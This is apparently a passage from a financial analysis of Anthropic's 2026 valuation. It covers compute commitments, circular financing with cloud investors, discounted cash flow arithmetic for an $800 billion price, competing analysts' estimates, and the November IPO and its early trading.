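|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $70 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| Compute needed, at contract prices | $35 million | $50 million | $65 million |
| Compute paid for | $50 million | $50 million | $72.5 million |
| Other costs | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Profit or loss | –$20 million | $10 million | $17.5 million |

If demand falls 30% short of plan, a $10 million profit becomes a $20 million loss. The company would have lost only $5 million if it had paid just for the compute it used. The other $15 million is the cost of idle chips. If demand is 30% above plan, profit rises by only $7.5 million, because the extra capacity is expensive. Anthropic faced something like this excess demand in the third quarter of 2026. Its long contracts are partly an attempt to avoid a repeat, and Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to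 replace short-term compute with cheaper, dedicated infrastructure of its own as it becomes available. But signing for more capacity now increases the potential loss if demand later falls short.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed well aware of this when he spoke to Fortune for a cover story in December 2025. He expected that Anthropic's revenue might pass OpenAI's within a year and added, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Fortune (2026) repeated the remark in June. Data centers take years to plan and build, so a lab has to guess demand well in advance. The faster it expects to grow, the more expensive a mistake about timing becomes. If revenue arrives a year late, a company that expected to grow by 20% a year falls 17% below plan, and one that expected to double falls 50% below. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times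 that of a year earlier, so a one-year delay would have left it with 8% of what it had expected. Nobody forecasts growth like that for the coming years, but the commitments are still based on revenue multiplying.

Most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and their total purchase commitments equal only about a fifth of the compute payments Anthropic owes in the next year. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to multi-year minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them.

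Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, treats the commitments as a default risk and puts the company's bond rating at BB+, one notch below investment grade. He also notes that the spending has hardly appeared in Anthropic's accounts so far, either as capital expenditure or as debt. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised well over $100 billion more in November. It could pay the next twelve months' commitments from savings even with no customers. Sean notes that payments come due only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data center is delayed, the payment is too. The danger is greater in later years, if growth has stalled by then and the savings are gone.

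### How the money goes around

Some of the companies that Anthropic has promised to pay also own part of it. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales. With Amazon, it works like this:

1. Amazon invests in Anthropic. It put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 and about $5 billion more under an agreement signed in April 2026. The agreement offers up to another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.
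2. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon. It has committed to at least $110 billion through April 2036.
3. Amazon resells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a commission. Anthropic records the full price as revenue.
4. Rising revenue helps Anthropic raise money from other investors at a higher valuation.
5. Amazon raises the value of its stake to match and reports the increase as profit.

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, twice the cash it had invested by then. Of those gains, $12.3 billion came from an upward revaluation after Anthropic's February round. Amazon then carried its stake at $74.2 billion, based on the $380 billion valuation, and Nolan put it at $135 billion to $160 billion once the valuation reached $965 billion. Amazon received none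 of this in cash, and it will have to report losses the same way if Anthropic's price falls.

Google's arrangement is similar. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March, and Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business at least $121.3 billion through July 2033. Google also offers up to $20 billion of further financing, but some of that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. If Anthropic misses them, Google can defer that money, so it could be delayed when Anthropic most needed it.

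Chip companies also helped finance Anthropic. A financing vehicle borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In November, alongside its stock market listing, Anthropic privately sold 313 million non-voting shares for about $26.0 billion to seven companies that make chips, run data centers or do both: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). The seven companies paid more than a fifth of the $119.5 billion raised in the listing and the private sale together.

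### Does the circle inflate revenue and price?

The first part of the charge is that investors' purchases inflate Anthropic's revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude and also buy it for their own use and products. Rolfes wrote in June that Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. He thought that excluding this revenue and counting partner sales net could reduce the run rate, then $47 billion, to between $25 billion and $35 billion.

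The prospectus supports a tighter limit. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together accounted for about 25%. These figures must count final customers, because nearly half of revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, and counting the cloud companies as the buyers of what they resell would have put at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft well above 10%. Their own purchases therefore made up at most about a quarter of revenue, even if all three were in the top five, and possibly far less. OpenAI, for comparison, got 9% of its 2025 revenue from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

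If the same limit applied in April, the worst case would have cut Anthropic's $30 billion run rate to $22.5 billion and raised the $800 billion offers from 27 to 36 times revenue. That would have been a serious difference, but the worst case is too harsh because it treats purchases by investors as worthless. If Microsoft puts Claude into an office program and its customers pay for that program, the demand is real even though Microsoft is an investor.

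Anthropic's defenders reply that end customers pay for most of the usage, and the evidence supports them. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. Rolfes, who takes the related-party problem seriously, concluded that accounting between partners could not produce adoption on that scale. Anthropic's operations also generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, after running costs, including compute. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. So in 2026 customers rather than investors were covering the compute bills. The charge was much stronger in 2025, when compute cost far more than Anthropic earned, and it could become so again if the new commitments outgrow sales.

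The second part of the charge is that a supplier can afford to overpay for a stake if the investment wins it extra business. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If half of those sales are profit, the chipmaker earns $5 billion and breaks even on shares worth only $5 billion. An ordinary investor who paid the same price would lose half its money. This works only if the lab would otherwise have bought fewer chips or bought them elsewhere. Anthropic was so short of compute in 2026 that it would probably have bought nearly everything on offer anyway, which reduces the extra profit a supplier could count against the price of its shares.

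Supplier investment is also a weak explanation for the April offers. Business Insider attributed the offers to venture capital firms, which have no chips or data centers to sell, and in November the suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public. Suppliers may still have influenced the price indirectly. A venture fund might reasonably pay more for a lab that Amazon and Google have promised to keep financing, and those promises depend partly on the growth the fund expects.

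Better disclosure would settle much of this. The most useful figure would be what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other supplier-shareholders each pay for Claude for their own use, with resales listed separately. If these purchases made up 3% of revenue, the first part of the charge would be trivial, but at 20% it would be a problem for any valuation based on revenue. The resales need checking too, because some cloud customers may be spending free credits or money already promised to Amazon or Google, and might not choose Claude if it needed a new budget. A list of large customers that depend on venture funding would show how much revenue could disappear if investors lost interest in AI startups.

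To interpret the share price, it would help to compare what Anthropic pays its shareholders for compute with what it pays suppliers that own no stake. If Amazon charged noticeably more than an unconnected provider for equivalent chips, part of its investment would in effect be a rebate on those charges, and the price it paid for the shares would overstate what it thought they were worth.

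## How much future revenue and profit would justify $800 billion

Anthropic had no record of steady profits in April 2026, so only cash it would earn years later could justify a price of $800 billion. Investors convert future cash into a value today with a method called discounted cash flow. They can also start from the price and solve for the cash the company would have to produce.

### From future cash to a price today

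An investor who can earn 12% a year on an equally risky investment won't give up $100 today for less than $112 a year from now. So $112 due in a year is worth $100 today, and each further year of waiting divides the value by 1.12 again. At that rate, $100 due in four years is worth about $64 today.

If a company's cash grows at a steady rate, the price an investor can pay for the company is next year's cash divided by the gap between the investor's required return and the growth rate. For example, suppose a business will produce $9 next year and 3% more each year after that. An investor who wants a 12% annual return can pay $100 for it, because 9 ÷ (0.12 – 0.03) = 100. The cash provides 9% of the return, and the business becomes 3% more valuable every year.

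For a company whose profits lie further off, analysts often combine the two steps. They choose a year by which they expect growth to have settled down, value the company at the end of that year, and discount the result back to the present:

Value today = free cash flow × (1 + g) ÷ (r – g) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Free cash flow is the cash left in the chosen year after operating costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require, g is the growth rate after the chosen year, and n is the number of years until then.

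The discount rate rises with risk. Cape Fear Advisors put the return on US government bonds at about 5% in October, so a rate of 12% includes roughly 7 percentage points for risk. The growth rate has to be modest because it applies forever, and a company growing 8% a year in an economy growing 4% would eventually be larger than the economy.

This version of the formula ignores cash flows before the chosen year. If Anthropic burned $20 billion of cash a year from 2027 to 2029, the total would have a present value of about $48 billion, and later cash flows would have to be about 6% larger to justify an $800 billion price.

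### PitchBook's calculation for $965 billion

In his June note for PitchBook, Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round, assuming a 12% discount rate and 3% long-run growth. The formula above gives nearly the same range, $118 billion to $133 billion, with three to four years of discounting.

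Rolfes assumed that Anthropic would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow. At 35%, $120 billion of cash takes about $345 billion of revenue. At 30%, $135 billion takes $450 billion. From an annual pace of $50 billion, revenue would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year, a rate he called "without precedent at this scale". He also set out three other scenarios:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value today |
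|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | under 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Even the bear case assumes that salaries and other overheads grow more slowly than revenue. Without that, Rolfes put the value below $150 billion.

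The May price was above his whole base range, while $800 billion is inside it, toward the top. That doesn't quite make the April offers reasonable by his standards, because by June he knew Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion. Someone drawing up the same scenarios in April, starting from $30 billion, would probably have picked lower revenue figures for 2030.

### The same calculation for $800 billion

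With Rolfes' two rates and four years of discounting, the steps are:

1. An investor who pays $800 billion and wants 12% a year needs the company to be worth $1,259 billion after four years (800 × 1.12⁴).
2. To be worth that much at the end of 2030, it must produce $113 billion of free cash flow in 2031 (1,259 × 0.09).
3. Cash flow grows by 3% between the two years, so the 2030 figure is $110 billion (113 ÷ 1.03).
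4. If the company keeps 35% of revenue as free cash flow, it needs $314 billion of revenue in 2030. If it keeps 30%, it needs $367 billion.

The calculation uses four years for simplicity, although in April the end of 2030 was more than four and a half years away. Using the longer period would raise the answer, while including the cash earned during 2030, which the formula leaves out, would lower it. Making both corrections still gives $110 billion.

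The required revenue is 10 to 12 times Anthropic's April run rate of $30 billion, and 35 to 41 times the revenue it had booked over the previous twelve months. Starting from the April run rate, revenue would have to grow by 74% to 80% a year until the middle of 2030.

The required free cash flow is about equal to Apple's annual profit. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings to justify its $2 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) lists Apple's latest annual profit as $112 billion on revenue of $416 billion, Alphabet's as $132 billion on $403 billion, and Amazon's as $77.7 billion. Net profit differs from free cash flow, but the two are close enough for a rough comparison.

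A cash margin of 30% to 35% is also ambitious for a company that spent more than half of its revenue on compute in 2026. Suppose that by 2030 compute takes 45 cents of each dollar of revenue, cloud partners still take 8, and everything else takes 10. That leaves 37 cents before tax and about 29 after the 21% US federal tax on profits, just short of the range. "Everything else" cost about 41 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026, including stock pay and donations. Cutting it to 10 is plausible if revenue grows tenfold and the staff doesn't, but Anthropic would also have to limit its compute spending while competitors keep training larger models.

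### Changing the discount rate and the margin

Investors could reasonably disagree about both numbers. The table shows what $800 billion requires in 2030 if long-run growth stays at 3%:

| Discount rate | Free cash flow needed | Revenue at a 20% margin | Revenue at a 30% margin | Revenue at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 billion | $398 billion | $265 billion | $199 billion |
| 12% | $110 billion | $550 billion | $367 billion | $275 billion |
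| 15% | $163 billion | $815 billion | $543 billion | $408 billion |

The largest revenue figure is four times the smallest, and none of these assumptions is absurd. A venture fund that expects many of its investments to fail may want a return of much more than 15% from the ones that succeed. Long-run growth matters less. At a 12% discount rate, changing it to 2% raises the cash requirement to $123 billion, and changing it to 4% lowers the requirement to $97 billion.

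The year in which growth slows matters far more. Rolfes acknowledged that his method assumes growth ends in 2030, which he called a conservative convention for any company still growing then. If cash flow instead grew by 20% a year from 2030 to 2035 and by 3% a year after that, the 2030 requirement would fall from $110 billion to $56 billion. Revenue of $160 billion to $190 billion would meet it.

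Stock market prices lead to a similar figure. In the first calculation, the company is worth 11.4 times its free cash flow at the end of 2030. Gerut reports that in August, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, traded at about 25 times their expected profit for the next year. At that multiple, a company worth $1,259 billion needs $50 billion of profit rather than $113 billion.

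So the April price could have been justified by 2030 revenue of about $160 billion if Anthropic were still growing fast by then, but may have needed more than twice as much if it weren't. The lower figure assumes a 30% cash margin, which a company still growing by 20% a year may not manage, because growth uses up cash. It also assumes a high multiple in 2030, which would itself depend on expectations for the years after 2030.

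### The forecast for 2028

In August, Wang reported in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* that Anthropic projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, citing two people familiar with the company's finances. If Anthropic met that forecast, it would already have met the looser requirement. To meet the stricter one, $314 billion to $367 billion in 2030, it would need to grow 25% to 39% a year for two more years.

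The forecast wasn't a test of the April price. It appeared four months later, when investors were discussing a stock market valuation of about $2 trillion, and there is no public evidence that the April bidders had seen a similar forecast. A company preparing to sell shares also has an incentive to be optimistic, although Anthropic's run rates had so far been too low when used as forecasts.

Bankers used projected 2028 revenue to set a revenue multiple. Wang's sources said that looking two years ahead was unusual, and that bankers did it because Anthropic was growing so quickly and had no mature profit to value. Anthropic would be valued at 10 to 10.5 times that revenue at $2 trillion, and 4 to 4.2 times at $800 billion. These multiples are far lower than those of the comparison companies Wang mentions, such as the data analysis company Palantir at 53 and the internet infrastructure company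 Cloudflare at 41.6, but those two are based on expected 2026 revenue, most of which the companies had already earned or could foresee.

A multiple of future revenue also leaves out the profit margin. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, published a calculator that takes three numbers: revenue in 2028, the profit margin, and what investors will pay for each dollar of profit. If revenue is $195 billion and investors pay 25 times profit, an $800 billion value requires a margin of 16%. The margin would have to be 22% for someone who invested at that value in April 2026 to earn 12% a year until the end of 2028.

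Demand could fall short of the revenue forecast. ION Analytics described a scenario in which the market is too small for $200 billion of revenue and training costs keep cash margins from rising, though it stressed that this was "not even a base case".

### Why later valuations differ by a factor of ten

More analysts published valuations as the stock market listing approached, all using information that nobody had in April. *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026), from the research firm New Constructs, was the most pessimistic. Damodaran published a valuation two days after the prospectus. Khan's *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (2026) was the most optimistic, although Rolfes, at Morningstar's subsidiary PitchBook, had been much more cautious in June.

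| Valuation | Price under discussion | Estimated value | Revenue assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolfes, June 9 | $965 billion, from the May round | $550–875 billion in the base case | $250–350 billion in 2030 |
| New Constructs, October 6 | $2 trillion, the reported target for the listing | $144 billion (low), $1.1 trillion (middle) | growth of 20% or 36% a year from 2028 |
| Damodaran, October 28 | $1.5–2 trillion, the bankers' reported range | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 |
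| Khan, November 9 | no listing price yet | $1.7 trillion, with a range of $500 billion to $3 trillion | growth of 47% a year for five years |

New Constructs also worked backward from the $2 trillion price. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, it assumed an after-tax operating margin of 10% immediately and for the next decade, with revenue growing elevenfold in 2026, doubling in 2027, and then rising 56% a year until 2035. That leads to $3.6 trillion of revenue and $358 billion of profit, twice Nvidia's. The revenue figure is so high in large part because the assumed margin is low. A company that keeps 10 cents of each dollar needs twice as much revenue to make the same profit as one that keeps 20.

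In New Constructs' lowest scenario, the margin rises gradually to 20% over a decade and revenue grows by 20% a year after 2027. After-tax operating profit would reach $89 billion in 2035, about what Meta makes now, yet the firm values Anthropic at only $144 billion. That seems low even for those assumptions. If all of the $89 billion were free cash flow, Anthropic would be worth about $367 billion today at Rolfes' rates. New Constructs presumably deducts heavy investment or liabilities before 2035, or assumes less growth afterward. Its middle case values Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, well above the April offers.

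More fundamentally, the firm argues that Anthropic has no pricing power. It cites an index of token prices that fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.97 at the end of August. Labs charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text. A lab can still profit when prices fall if its costs also fall and customers buy more. In *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, Armstrong (2026) notes that quarterly growth accelerated from 48% to 132% after Anthropic cut its price in November 2025. But he concludes that volume has to keep growing faster than prices fall, on compute that Anthropic has contracted for years in advance. He compares the business to a film studio, whose success depends on its next release.

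Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, is more optimistic about the size of the market. Zhitong Finance, a Chinese news service, reported his main figures: revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, a cost of capital of 9.74%, and $3 of extra sales for each dollar invested. At that sales ratio, growing revenue from roughly $60 billion to $1 trillion would take a little over $300 billion of investment. His best case for 2036 revenue was $1.5 trillion and his worst case was $200 billion. At the same margin, the worst case would produce $55 billion of operating profit before tax, half the free cash flow needed in 2030 to justify $800 billion under the stricter calculation.

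Damodaran puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 at more than $8 billion, which he got by subtracting one large non-cash charge from the net loss. The quarterly accounts show a loss of about $0.7 billion. The difference hardly affects a $1.48 trillion valuation that depends mostly on results in the 2030s.

Damodaran and Rolfes disagree less about the business than their valuations suggest. If revenue reached $300 billion in 2030, the middle of Rolfes' base case, it would need to grow about 22% a year to reach Damodaran's $1 trillion in 2036. Rolfes' valuation excludes that growth. Damodaran also uses a lower discount rate, which would reduce the free cash flow needed to justify $800 billion from $110 billion to $76 billion.

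If Anthropic's 2026 revenue comes to about $53 billion, as its October pace suggests, growth of 47% a year would bring it to roughly $365 billion in 2031. Rolfes' method would value a company with that revenue at $710 billion to $830 billion, less than half of the $1.7 trillion in Khan's *Chasing New Frontiers* (2026). Most of the gap comes from Khan's expectation that Anthropic will earn unusually high returns on its investment for ten years, thanks to its research know-how, its pricing power with businesses and its long compute contracts. An analyst who doubted that would get a much lower valuation from the same sales forecast.

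In Khan's bull case, Anthropic takes 14% of all spending on software and IT services within five years. The published figures for this case don't fit together well, because a $3 trillion valuation at 26 times 2027 sales implies about $115 billion of sales that year, less than the $131 billion implied by his base case. In his bear case, with growth of 22% a year, Anthropic is worth $500 billion. So even in November, after a huge increase in revenue, an analyst with a favorable view of the company could describe a plausible future in which $800 billion had been too much.

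In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that it is almost impossible to see how revenue could reach Damodaran's scale. Anthropic and OpenAI would need more than $1 trillion a year, he says, while Chinese companies give away models that can do most tasks cheaply. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, which contradicts his further claim that almost nobody has a use for the most advanced ones. His point about price is harder to dismiss, because a cheap model can limit what the best model's owner charges without being as good. But it is a better objection to $1.48 trillion than to $800 billion, which needs at most about a third of a trillion dollars in annual revenue under Rolfes' assumptions.

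*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates of how much extra AI revenue companies need each year by 2030 to justify their infrastructure spending. The estimates run from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion, five or six times current AI revenue. Anthropic's $314 billion to $367 billion would be 10% to 15% of that, a share that looks attainable if the total does.

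### Phalippou's objection

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks nobody can know any of this. His *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026) responds to the price range in Anthropic's November 10 filing, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. He accepts that one might forecast an electric utility's cash flows. But he sees no evidence that would let anyone attach meaningful probabilities to the outcomes for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, in an industry where the technical leader can change within months.

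His reasons are mostly about competition. In March, 22 points separated the four leading labs on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, with Anthropic at 1,503 and OpenAI at 1,481. He argues that high barriers keep newcomers out but don't protect one rich company from several others already in the market. He also questions how much of the value will go to the labs rather than to the chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers they depend on.

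Phalippou jokes that the difference between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably comes from assuming 3.5% growth instead of 3%. In the formula above, that change adds only 6% to the valuation. The large differences come from revenue, margins and how long growth lasts, which supports his point that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. His own valuation of "under $1 billion" can't be meant literally, because Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Armstrong.

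Running the calculation in reverse doesn't require a forecast. Investors who pay $800 billion, want 12% a year and expect growth to end in 2030 are betting that Anthropic will have roughly $350 billion of revenue that year. The calculation can't predict whether it will, but investors can compare the figure with Apple's profits or the size of software budgets. Phalippou himself works backwards this way. He calculates that, at 25 times profit, $1.4 trillion requires $56 billion of lasting annual profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. By the same calculation, $800 billion requires $32 billion of profit and $160 billion of revenue, before any return for the years of waiting.

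He also approves of how private equity buyers value companies, which is to set a holding period and a target return and then work out the most they can pay. The April bidders could have used the same method. A fund that wanted 12% a year for four years had to believe it could sell at a valuation of $1.26 trillion, or $1.95 trillion if it wanted 25% a year.

Cape Fear Advisors calculate that a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years if Anthropic's revenue came to about $82 billion in the next year, and 11.4% to 13.9% if it came to $193 billion. They assume in both cases that growth then follows Alphabet's best ten-year record. Under the same assumptions, a buyer at $800 billion would earn 12–15% a year in the first case and 22–25% in the second, ignoring new shares issued since April. Anthropic's history was too short to show which revenue figure was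 more likely.

Reversing the calculation therefore answers only part of Phalippou's objection. The investor still has to choose a discount rate, a margin and a date when growth ends, and those choices alone can change the required revenue fourfold. But it lets people who disagree about whether $800 billion is "too much" argue about specific numbers, which they can check against later results.

### A small chance of very large profits

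A price can be fair even if the company will probably never be worth that much. Suppose a company has a 12% chance of being worth $3 trillion, Khan's bull case, and an 88% chance of being worth $500 billion, his bear case. The probability-weighted average is $800 billion (0.12 × 3,000 + 0.88 × 500), so a buyer at that price would break even on average, despite an 88% chance of losing money.

An 8% chance that Anthropic becomes worth $10 trillion, about twice Nvidia's value in August, also averages out to $800 billion, even if the shares are worthless in every other case. Venture capital funds are used to such bets because a few investments produce most of their profit. That may be partly why they bid so much for a company that was still losing money, although none of the April bidders explained their reasoning in public.

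No available evidence can distinguish an 8% chance from a 4% chance, which would make the shares worth half as much. An investor who is free to choose both the size of the payoff and its probability can justify almost any price. Phalippou's criticism seems strongest here, because a reverse calculation can show how large the payoff must be but not how likely it is.

Investors can allow for failure by averaging over good and bad outcomes, as here, or by forecasting success and discounting it at a high rate. Someone who averages in a large chance of collapse and also applies a venture fund's 25% discount rate counts the same risk twice, and will reject companies that are worth buying.

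### Regulation and accidents

Damodaran lists changes in regulation among the risks to his valuation. New Constructs gives more weight to the risk of disaster. It notes that of the 261 pages in the leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, only 48 cover the business and 80 cover risk factors, including a warning that AI "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Even a small yearly chance of disaster can have a large effect on the price, because it applies to every future year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that an accident, or a government's response to one, ends Anthropic's profits for good. A 12% discount rate then becomes about 14.3% (1.12 ÷ 0.98), and the free cash flow Anthropic would need in 2030, if it survives until then, to justify $800 billion rises from $110 billion to $150 billion.

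Most regulation would do less damage. A rule that delayed each new model by six months might cost Anthropic some sales, and mandatory testing would add to its expenses. An investor would include these effects in the revenue and margin forecasts rather than the discount rate. Rules that were harder for makers of cheap open models to meet could even help Anthropic by easing the pressure on its prices. But an accident at a competitor could bring restrictions on every lab, so Anthropic's shareholders also bear the risk that other companies are careless.

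New Constructs goes further and argues that AI labs can't exist as businesses without legal immunity from the harm their products cause. That is too strong, because drug companies and airlines can also cause terrible harm, and they stay in business with insurance, safety rules and occasional large settlements. But nobody has a long record of AI accidents from which to estimate the cost, so an insurer would have to guess at it, much as an investor does.

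Anthropic may also give up revenue voluntarily. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns, and in April it was already withholding its Mythos model from general release. Damodaran complains that this legal form and the founders' voting power together let the company do almost anything with shareholders' money. A cautious buyer would assume that some of the future cash will never reach shareholders. But if such restraint makes a ruinous accident less likely, it could be worth more to shareholders than it costs. In the example above, reducing the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would lower the required cash flow by about $21 billion.

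We can learn very little from the share price about the worst outcome in the prospectus, which is that AI destroys humanity. Government bonds would then be worth as little as Anthropic's stock, so fear of that outcome gives an investor no financial reason to prefer one over the other.

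## How later prices and results compare with the April offers

Anthropic eventually raised money at a higher valuation than the $800 billion offered in mid-April. On April 29 Bloomberg Law reported that the company was weighing offers above $900 billion, which would value it above OpenAI, but that it had accepted none and the talks were at a very early stage. A month later it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion pre-money, or $965 billion post-money. If the mid-April offers were also pre-money, the price rose 12.5% in six weeks.

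The next figure, $2 trillion, was a forecast, not a bid. In August six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected an autumn listing at that valuation or higher, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. These investors already owned shares, so they stood to gain from a high valuation, and several said that Anthropic's executives had not settled on a target even in private. One backer thought that a company growing so fast should fetch at least 30 times revenue and put that at $3 trillion, which assumes $100 billion of revenue, more than Anthropic had at the time.

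The valuations under discussion fell in the autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that they went from close to $2 trillion at the end of September to a high end of $1.5 trillion, and then to about $1 trillion, which some large investors wanted after technology stocks fell in early November. Democrats had made big gains in the US midterm elections, investors feared tighter rules on AI and data centers, and the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). On November 10 Anthropic filed a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

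### One filing, two valuations

By midday, headlines put Anthropic's valuation at figures from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the filing supports all of these figures, because each is the price multiplied by a different number of shares.

The smaller count, 13.09 billion, is the number of shares Anthropic expected to have outstanding after the listing and the private sale to its suppliers. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the larger is the fully diluted count, which adds options and restricted stock units (shares promised to employees who stay long enough). Dividing $1.405 trillion by $78 gives about 18.0 billion shares.

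| Share count | Shares | Value at $70 | Value at $78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 13.09 billion | $916 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| Fully diluted | 18.0 billion | $1.26 trillion | $1.40 trillion |

The best estimate of the company's value lies between the figures from the two share counts. Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share for $20 when the shares trade at $80. The option is worth about $60, but the fully diluted count includes it at $80 and the outstanding count leaves it out. Restricted stock units cost employees nothing, but some people will leave before they receive theirs. The best estimate is probably nearer the higher figure, because Anthropic's value rose so fast that its older options are likely to have very low purchase prices.

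Only the fully diluted figure is comparable with the April offers, because valuations in private funding rounds use that share count. The Straits Times compared a target of up to $1.02 trillion with the May round's $965 billion, which makes the increase look like only 6% in more than five months. With fully diluted shares used for both, the top of the target range was 46% above the May valuation.

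### The listing and two weeks of trading

A low range can be a sales tactic. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than people expect "allows investors to 'bid up' the IPO" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). Whether or not Anthropic planned it, investors did bid the price up. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold its shares on November 18 at $83, above the range, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more.

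*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. With the extra shares, the fully diluted count is roughly 18.3 billion, which gives $1.52 trillion at $83 per share. The outstanding shares alone are worth about $1.1 trillion at that price.

Trading began the next day at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, so anyone who had bought at the offer price was briefly losing money. They rebounded to $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). In the first days of December they closed at $119.68 and reached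 a record $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

The price rose 62%, from $73.85 to $119.68, in ten days or less, though the prospects of a business rarely change that much so quickly. In fully diluted terms, the rise added about $840 billion, more than the whole company's valuation in the April offers.

The small number of available shares may be part of the explanation. The public bought 1.127 billion shares in the listing, about one in twelve of those outstanding, and existing holders usually have to wait some months before they can sell. The rebound also came around the time Anthropic joined an index of large companies, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes, and funds that track an index have to buy its members at any price. Doubters could push the price down on a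 stock exchange, which they couldn't do in April, but only a small part of the company was being traded.

### Run rates after April

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its valuation. In May the company put its run rate at more than $47 billion. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* that it was above $65 billion by the end of July. It was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the November filing, up $10 billion in a month.

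| 2026 | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | $30 billion | – |
| End of May | $47 billion | 25% |
| End of July | $65 billion | 18% |
| End of September | $71 billion | 5% |
| End of October | $81 billion | 14% |

The monthly rates are approximate, because Anthropic rounds its run rates and the May figure may date from earlier in the month. But growth clearly slowed over the summer, almost stalled by Anthropic's standards in August and September, and picked up in October. Mowshowitz had guessed this in late October, before the new figure came out.

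The accounts show the slowdown too. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. The dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the slowdown is more than the usual decline in percentage growth as a company gets bigger. Price cuts explain little of it, since adding back the $600 million that Anthropic says they cost would raise third-quarter growth only to 52%.

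Growing another 47% in the fourth quarter would require $24.9 billion of revenue. If the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month after October, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $21.5 billion, an increase of 27%. So percentage growth was probably still slowing, even after the better October. At that pace, the run rate would end the year at about $101 billion, near the bottom of the $100 billion to $120 billion range investors expected in August.

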